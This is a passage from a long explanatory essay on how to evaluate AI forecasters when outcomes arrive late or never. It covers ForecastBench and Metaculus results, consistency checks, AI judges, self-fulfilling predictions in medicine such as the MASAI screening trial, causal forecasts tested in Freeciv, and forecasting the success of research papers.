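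In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the best language model, and the leading models did only about as well as the median member of the public. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led on the platform questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 to the best AI's 0.059. By July, Cassi AI's system had overtaken them on those questions.

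The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. It tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead.

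Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. In its reply to the July announcement, it notes that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. About eight people answered each question, but Good Judgment normally uses at least 16. The AI systems have answered different, later questions, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The Institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes.

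Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour machines. The data series are public and have long histories, and developers have known since 2024 which ones the benchmark uses. The Institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on these questions, so it gives more weight to Cassi's result on platform questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many of those are data questions too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

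Some superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. For example, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still was in April. By July, 17 entries were above them, which luck alone is less likely to explain. The Institute's own analysis suggests that the early rankings are fairly stable.

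The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new data questions. The new round would answer the complaint that the human forecasts are old. Good Judgment expects little from the round if forecasters again work alone on the same kinds of question.

Neither side's evidence covers long-range forecasts. A new system enters the main leaderboard after 50 days, when only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts from the data series can have settled. Even the oldest forecasts on ForecastBench are less than two and a half years old.

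### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

On Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same months, so the human baseline is never out of date. The site compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
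|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval spring results* reports a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring figure. The summer gap was even less distinguishable from chance, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In July, Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus as evidence that professionals beat bots by a large margin every quarter, which was true of most earlier rounds but not of spring 2026.

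The professionals have kept some lead as individuals. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, and the professionals as a group took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot combining Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search came 33rd of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A specialised system from the company Preseen came third. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), when bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. A bot was leading that contest on 20 August.

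The summer questions ran from May to August, so they show parity only on forecasts of a few months at most. Scott Alexander, who writes about forecasting, accepts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and asks how quickly the advantage fades on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The models have improved since, and nobody has published a new measurement. But the finding shows that a good record on one kind of question doesn't automatically carry over to another, even over the same horizon.

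### Does accuracy last as the horizon grows?

People have made long-range forecasts for decades, but Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters often worded them too vaguely to judge. Skill at short-range forecasting also may not transfer to long-range questions. People scored on questions that span a few months learn to predict little change, because that is usually the best guess. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that this habit could mislead them over ten years.

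The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists for long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers two subjects that change slowly. Forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that national borders would change over the same periods.

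Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, and forecasters from other fields had 0.057. Errors grew by about 0.002 for each year of horizon, or 0.04 between the 5-year and the 25-year forecasts. The events also became more common as the window lengthened. Of the 42 cases, one had become a nuclear power within five years, four within ten and five within 25. Someone who knew those rates in advance and gave every country the same probability would have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. The experts' scores worsened less than this baseline did, so their lead over it grew, and their larger errors don't show that their skill faded.

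On borders, experts did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on the other subject. Both groups still beat the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster on the subject where expertise gave no advantage in the shorter forecasts. If a model's detailed knowledge gives it no advantage over a generalist at one year, an evaluator could take that as a weak reason to trust its ten-year predictions less, though the evidence covers only two subjects.

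The study calls its own evidence wobbly. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which forecasters had a chance of succeeding. The scores at different horizons also overlap, because a country that tests a bomb in the first year counts as an event in the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts. Some of the agreement between short-range and long-range accuracy is therefore built in. The proliferation results depend entirely on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

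In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity, over periods from a couple of years to the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, although both groups underestimated AI progress. Individually, they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

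The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-range questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose views about the year 2100 deserved more trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants were as worried as the rest, so their record can't settle the disagreement.

This is weaker than a finding that short-range accuracy doesn't predict long-range accuracy, which nobody can test until the long-range questions settle. With only 38 questions settled, luck also accounts for some of the differences between participants' scores, which could hide a weak correlation. The next batch of questions settles in 2030 and will allow a direct comparison at horizons of up to eight years.

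Economists can test much longer horizons because their data go back further. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested six statistical models on ten economic variables from many countries. For variables that tend to return to an average, a very simple model that assumes such a return was reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years. For variables without that tendency, a random walk, which forecasts no change and assumes each year's movement is unpredictable, was also reasonably well calibrated at both horizons.

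Calibration here means that ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time do so about that often. Forecasts can achieve this by giving wide ranges. If a random walk typically moves 2 points in a year, it typically moves 2 × √25, or 10 points, over 25 years, and the forecast range has to widen to match. Calibrated long-range forecasts are therefore possible, at least for variables with a long history, but the result doesn't show that they are precise enough to act on. These simple models are also good baselines, because a language model's ten-year inflation forecast adds little if a random walk does as well.

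For the technology protocol, evaluators could ask the model for the probability that each claim comes true by the end of each year from 2027 to 2031. Each December, they could compare the model's Brier score with the baseline's for the forecasts due that year. Suppose the model's score is 20% lower than the baseline's at one year, 12% lower at two and 5% lower at three. Evaluators would then have little reason to expect much of an advantage at five. A steady 20% advantage would be encouraging, but less so for technologies whose main obstacles, such as building a factory, come late.

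### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some errors are visible as soon as a model makes its forecasts. If a model gives a 60% chance that a company will sell a tandem panel by 2031 and a 50% chance that it won't, the two forecasts can't both be right, because they add up to 110%.

If the model had to trade at those prices, a bettor could sell it one ticket that pays $1 if the company succeeds, for 60 cents, and another that pays $1 if it fails, for 50 cents. The bettor would collect $1.10, pay out exactly $1 whatever happens, and keep 10 cents. The same flaw worsens the model's Brier score, where lower is better. Lowering both forecasts by 5 points, to 55% and 45%, improves the combined score in either case, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the company succeeds and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it fails.

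Fluri and colleagues, who proposed such checks for models that people can't otherwise evaluate, also applied them to chess. Their results for Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, show that a model can be excellent overall and still make errors that a beginner could point out. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 20% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in 0.09% it changed by more than 0.5. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures only by a factor of between three and seven.

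A contradiction between forecasts proves an error, but whether a model with fewer contradictions also forecasts better is a separate question. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared eight language models, with and without written-out reasoning. They measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it, and counted a check as failed if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the checks on opposite outcomes.

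They then compared the contradictions with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. A positive correlation means that the more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
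| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second way of measuring contradictions gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The best single check involves conditional probabilities. If a model gives a 50% chance that a company builds a pilot line, and a 40% chance that the company sells panels if it builds one, the model should give a 20% chance that both happen. A model probably can't pass many such checks without some coherent picture of how events depend on one another.

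Better models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency checks correlated more strongly, but not by a wide margin on the measure in the table. The researchers also left out models that forecast worse than chance, and the questions they could score all settled within a few months in 2024. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that settle by the end of 2028, so it is not yet known whether consistency also correlates with accuracy over several years.

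A model can also easily pass consistency checks without predicting well. One that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly. Detailed, coherent forecasts can also be wrong. Suppose a model gives every technology claim 90% and its opposite 10%, and 20% of the claims come true. Its forecasts are always consistent, but its Brier score is 0.65. A second model that gives the claims 20% and their opposites 85% is inconsistent every time, yet it scores a better 0.16.

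Paleka and colleagues tried correcting a model's contradictions by replacing its forecasts with the nearest consistent ones. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Training a model to pass consistency checks may therefore make those checks useless as evidence of its accuracy or its consistency elsewhere.

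Checking forecasts for consistency across time horizons suits long-range forecasts particularly well. A model that gives an event a 10% chance within five years and 8% within ten has made an error, since anything that happens within five years also happens within ten. Forecasts of 10% and 12% are consistent, but they imply that the risk drops to about 2% in the second five years, which needs an explanation. If the risk is a constant *f* per period, the chance over *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so 10% in five years becomes 41% in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters raised their estimates too little as the period grew. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate.

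### Scoring forecasters against one another

If no outcome is available, a forecaster can be paid for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without communicating. Members of each group try to predict the other group's median answer and earn more the closer they get.

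If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, the best guess at its median is the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth. The method therefore rewards effort and honesty. Karger and colleagues tested it on questions whose outcomes could be checked, and people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid according to the outcomes. Researchers can also use it for questions that no outcome will ever settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented.

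Scoring forecasters against another group's median gives them no reason to report what only they know. If a forecaster has good evidence for 30% but expects the other group's median to be 10%, they can expect a penalty of 0.04 for reporting 30% and none for reporting 10%. Because the score rewards agreement, it also rewards mistakes that come from assumptions both groups share. ForecastBench's use of crowd forecasts has the same weakness until a question settles.

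The danger of shared error is greater with language models. Two groups made up of copies of one model would agree almost perfectly, even when they were wrong. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share its errors. Reciprocal scoring may be useful for getting careful estimates from people, but agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that they are right.

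### AI judges and a few true outcomes

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. A judge model could label each of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions as likely correct or incorrect in an hour. Some labels will be wrong, but developers can use a few true outcomes to correct for the errors on average.

Suppose the judge approves 90% of the 1,000 predictions. The evaluators have the true outcomes for a random 100 of them. On those 100, the judge approved 88%, but only 78% were correct, so it was too generous by 10 points. The corrected estimate is 90% − 10 points, or 80%. In general,

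estimate = average verdict on all cases + average of (truth − verdict) on the cases with outcomes

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, and it becomes more precise as the judge improves, because the judge's verdicts on the other 900 cases are then more informative.

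How much more precise depends on the correlation *ρ* between verdict and truth. With the best weighting and a very large number of judged cases, *n* true outcomes are worth as much as

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

outcomes without a judge. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt worked out what this means for the strongest models in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correction can do better than double the value of the true labels. In their experiments, the gain was smaller still.

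Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its judge catches every error but also rejects a quarter of the correct answers, so the judge is also right 80% of the time. Then *ρ*² is 0.375, and 100 true outcomes are worth 160. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, with the same pattern of errors, 100 outcomes would be worth 198. A judge that was right 95% of the time about the first model could make them worth 400, but evaluators of long-range forecasts are unlikely to have one, because a judge that could identify failing five-year predictions so reliably would be a better forecaster than the model, and people would use it instead.

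The true outcomes also have to be a random sample of all the cases. They rarely are for long-range forecasts, because some kinds of outcome arrive sooner than others. In the earlier example, 40 of the 500 newer technology claims had settled after two years, and all 40 had come true. A judge that expected every claim to come true would have been right about all 40, so the correction would have been zero.

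## Handling predictions that change what happens

Suppose a model predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 30% risk of a heart attack within ten years, which would be correct without treatment. Their doctors see the forecasts and prescribe a drug that halves the risk, so 150 patients have heart attacks instead of 300. The model has then predicted twice as many heart attacks as occurred. A second model that predicted 15% for everyone would have a better Brier score (0.128 against 0.150). But doctors who relied on the second model might have treated nobody, in which case 300 patients would have had heart attacks.

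The model's ranking can also look worse. Suppose the doctors have another 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, whom they don't treat. Without any treatment, the model's AUC across all 2,000 patients would be 0.66. Treating the first group lowers its risk to 15%, close to the second group's 10%, and the AUC falls to 0.56. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* notes that effective treatment makes a model of untreated risk appear to overestimate risk, however doctors choose whom to treat. Epidemic forecasts have the same problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast may lead to drastic public health measures and then look wrong because the measures worked.

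### Withholding treatment because of a forecast

A forecast can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and the model predicts a lower chance for people who have had stem-cell transplants. Without ECMO, more of them die, which seems to confirm the forecasts. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because they no longer receive it.

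Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients this way while its AUC stays the same or even rises. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

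| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Using the model causes 20 more patients to die within six months. It also widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes the patients easier to rank. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was performing better than before.

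A higher AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a simple case, in which doctors had treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

| Predicted event | Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
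| Heart attack | Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Heart attack | Everybody | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Survival | Nobody | Patients likely to survive | Benefit | Harm |
| Survival | Everybody | Patients likely to survive | Harm | Benefit |

In the simulations, harmful models arose under ordinary treatment effects, and their AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Real hospitals rarely fit the table exactly, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others.

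Calibration is more informative here. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have changed either group's outcomes. But poor calibration doesn't by itself mean that a model did harm. The heart attack model was also badly calibrated after doctors began using it, because they prevented half of the heart attacks. Survival can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a new drug or sicker patients.

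Some researchers argue that any prediction model that ignores cause and effect may be futile or harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call this overstated, because such models are meant to estimate a person's risk, not to show what would change it. That is a fair defence of a forecast used to plan hospital beds, but a weaker one if doctors use the forecast to decide whom to treat.

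### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

A model can learn a misleading pattern from past treatment even if no model influenced that treatment. In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program from this project that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they did better than average. If doctors had used the rule to send them home, some would probably have died.

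The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers rejected the networks anyway. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they could not know what similar errors the networks contained. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

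Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 of the patients to build a model that graphs the effect of each risk factor. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and again linked asthma to lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspect that those patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

Testing the models on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those with asthma had also gone to intensive care. Correcting the model would probably have slightly worsened its score on the old records. *From algorithms to action* explains that such models predict what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they always have. The pneumonia researchers wanted to use the predictions to change who was admitted, so this assumption would no longer have held.

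### Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Machine learning usually assumes that cases and outcomes come from a fixed distribution. They replace it with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters *θ*. The model's average loss is then

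PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

where *Z* is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. Changing *θ* changes both the forecasts and the outcomes.

A bank can make borrowers it considers risky more likely to default by charging them higher interest. For example, 70% of a group might default if the bank forecasts a 50% default rate, with each extra percentage point in the forecast raising the actual rate by a quarter of a point.

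| Forecast | Default rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

A bank forecasts that 70% of borrowers will default, and 75% do. It retrains the model, which now forecasts 75%, and 76.25% default. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 76.7%, where it matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the resulting outcomes leaves it unchanged.

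The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but a forecast of 90% has a better Brier score because it pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Of the four forecasts, the one with the best score is also the worst for the borrowers. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome.

Retraining reliably reaches a stable model only under certain conditions, including that outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest average loss.

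### Three remedies and what they cost

Evaluators have three main ways to deal with these effects, and the right one depends on what they want to know.

| Remedy | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the forecasts | Are they accurate if nobody acts on them? | Patients can't benefit from a good forecast |
| Record treatment and estimate the untreated risk | Would they have been accurate without treatment? | The answer depends on assumptions about the treatment |
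| Randomise who gets the forecasts | Does using them help? | The trial is large and slow, and tests one way of using one model |

Hiding the forecasts, as in a silent trial, removes the model's influence on outcomes but not the influence of ordinary treatment. This works well for short-term forecasts, but with a six-year cancer forecast, researchers would have to withhold high scores from patients for years. Testing the model on stored scans taken before it existed avoids that problem, although doctors may still have treated some of the patients.

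If doctors act on the forecasts, evaluators can record who was treated and estimate what would have happened without treatment. Dropping the treated patients from the analysis can bias the result. Suppose doctors treat the 500 sickest-looking of 1,000 heart patients. Without treatment, those 500 would have a risk of 40%, while the other 500 have a risk of 20%. A model that correctly predicts an average untreated risk of 30% across all 1,000 will seem to overestimate if that average is compared with outcomes in only the untreated 500.

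Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (*Invited Commentary*, 2021) favour using results from other sources, such as clinical trials, to adjust for treatment that starts after the prediction. If a trial found that the drug halves the risk, 150 heart attacks among 1,000 treated patients imply 150/0.5 = 300 without treatment, which matches the forecast. But if the drug lowers these patients' risk by only 40%, there would have been 150/0.6 = 250 without treatment, and the model did overestimate.

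Neither remedy shows whether patients are better off. For that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Assigning whole practices also prevents a doctor who sees forecasts for some patients from applying the lessons to others in the comparison group. Evaluators can also run the model for the comparison group without showing doctors its forecasts, which tests its accuracy under usual care in the same trial.

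An accurate model may not help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest test of this kind described here is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, the software Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and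 two read those that scored 10. Transpara detects cancers that are already present, so MASAI didn't test long-range forecasts, but a trial of Mirai could use the same design.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. These results don't show whether the women benefited, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness.

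The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers narrowly succeeded in ruling out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

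AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the ordinary-screening group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Apart from chance, the additional 65 must be cancers that would have surfaced later or never. Following both groups for longer could help distinguish these, because the ordinary-screening group would catch up if the cancers were going to surface later.

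Sánchez notes that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are only a surrogate for these outcomes. The software has also changed since the trial began. In a Norwegian comparison, a newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%).

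### "If A happens, will B?" and "Does A cause B?"

People who ask for forecasts about policy usually want to know what a decision would cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how a forecast can mislead them. An employee asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion. The model gave about 62% if the United States passed a law by the end of 2026 pausing the training of frontier AI, and about 8% if it didn't. It put the chance of the law passing at 1.5%, and reasoned that only a severe shock could make Congress act so quickly. The higher estimate reflected that shock, which would explain both the law and the damage, rather than any harm the model expected from the law.

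A law with no effect on disasters can produce these figures. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 possible futures, 2% contain a shock. Disaster occurs in 75% of the futures with a shock and 7.5% of the others, whether or not the law passes.

| | Law passes | Law doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 900 disasters in 1,200 futures (75%) | 600 in 800 (75%) |
| No shock | 22 in 294 (7.5%) | 7,328 in 97,706 (7.5%) |
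| All futures | 922 in 1,494 (62%) | 7,928 in 98,506 (8%) |

The bottom row answers "If the law passes, will there be a disaster?" To learn whether the law causes disasters, a policymaker has to compare futures that differ only in the law, as each of the first two rows does.

Alexander reports a similar suggestion from forecasting experts, that an AI could make separate forecasts for every combination of relevant circumstances and then compare those that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for an AI. The result is still wrong if the list of circumstances leaves out something important, such as the shock. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

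FutureSearch instead tells its model to imagine advising someone who is about to decide. It limits the method to decisions that one person will make soon, can't easily reverse, and has explained in full. A charity's decision about a grant may qualify, but the pause law doesn't, and the company acknowledges it hasn't solved that example. The company's evidence that the method works comes from reading the model's reasoning, not from outcomes.

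If Congress doesn't pass the law, nobody can ever score the 62% forecast. If each such law has a 1.5% chance of passing, evaluators would need about 67 questions like this, on average, to score one forecast. Even then, they would see only what happened with the law, not what would have happened without it. Researchers running a medical trial can estimate that from a comparison group, but a country that passes one national law doesn't have one.

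### Replaying history in Freeciv

In a computer game, evaluators can see both branches. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute based on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The computer controls all the players. Forecasters get a report on the first 60 turns and estimate, for example, the chance that a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

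To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60 and make one change, either switching a civilisation to a republic or giving it 500 gold. Then they let the altered game continue and score the forecasts against what happens. The researchers impose the change themselves, so a hidden shock can't have caused it.

Nine models forecast the altered games with and without information about the change. Having that information improved every model's average score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This shows some ability to predict effects, but part of the improvement for the gold could come from simple arithmetic. In one sample game the richest civilisation had 455 gold, so a model could answer a question about its treasury better just by adding 500.

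In a check on a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a meaningless one, and 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if". But the republic condition made its forecasts worse than answering 50% every time, which is hard to reconcile with the gains for the other nine models. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, too small to be a full benchmark.

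One run of each branch also can't show how much of the difference comes from the change rather than luck. Lee and colleagues propose running the same game many times with different random numbers, which would give the actual probability of each outcome. They also plan to collect many unaltered games and score ordinary conditional forecasts, so they can measure how often models confuse the two kinds of question.

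Forecasting skill in Freeciv seems to carry over only partly to the real world. Across 30 models, Brier scores in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions about real data. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, but at 150 turns it was 0.17, which could be due to chance. These figures are for plain forecasts, and none exist for causal ones.

Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to predict, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between plain and causal forecasts should be different there. One possible reason is that Freeciv has fixed rules and scripted opponents, whereas a real law affects people who may find ways around it, and its effects may have no precedent. Success in Freeciv is therefore only weak evidence that a model should advise a government, although a model that can't tell a cause from a coincidence in the game probably shouldn't.

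Randomised trials offer a more realistic test. Before the MASAI trial's results came out, for example, evaluators could have sealed a model's forecasts of the interval cancer rate with and without AI, then compared each forecast with the rate in the matching arm of the trial.

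## Applying the method to AI claims that experts cannot judge

A research group choosing between two projects can ask a language model which is more likely to succeed. Experts can agree or disagree with the answer, but nobody knows whether it is right until someone carries out the projects. Evaluators can treat such a judgement like any other long-range forecast.

### Predicting which papers will succeed

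In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with research papers on language processing. Time zero for most of the models was January 2025. Without internet access, each model used stored records of papers from 2021 to 2024 to answer questions about 2025. The researchers collected the outcomes that autumn.

| Task | Question | Effect of letting the model search the records |
|---|---|---|
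| Citations | Which of four new papers will others cite most? | About 10 points more accurate |
| Awards | Which of four tiers, from "Findings" to "Best", will a paper reach? | Little change |
| Researchers | Which anonymous new paper did this professor write? | From almost none right to about two-thirds |
| Benchmarks | Will a model score 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 on a test? | Nearly all right either way |

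With a limit of 50 messages, the eleven models answered 31% to 56% of the questions correctly overall. These scores combine very different tasks. Matching a professor to a paper is closer to recognising a style than to forecasting, and the benchmark question was so easy that it did not separate the models. Some errors were also failures to answer, since the model used up its messages before answering in 504 of 1,759 logged runs.

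Awards were the hardest to predict. The best model got 41 of 122 questions right (33.6%), while random guessing among the four tiers would get about 30. If eleven people guessed at random, the best score would be at least that high about one time in five. For GPT-5.2, which had a later knowledge cutoff, the researchers moved time zero to 1 September 2025. Two of the three conferences had already announced their awards by then, so part of its test was a backtest with possible leakage.

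The citation task may have a leak too. According to the main text, the stored citation counts for older papers were from October 2025, but according to the appendix, the stored records were from time zero. If the October date is correct, the models could have learned from the counts which authors and subjects were attracting citations during the months they had to forecast.

Even without leaks, citations don't show whether a paper is right. Researchers cite papers because the authors are famous or the subject is fashionable, or to refute them. The 2025 papers also had less than a year to collect citations, so an idea that takes five years to catch on would count as a failure. Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the citation count, which is a surrogate for a quality nobody can observe. No later outcome could validate that surrogate.

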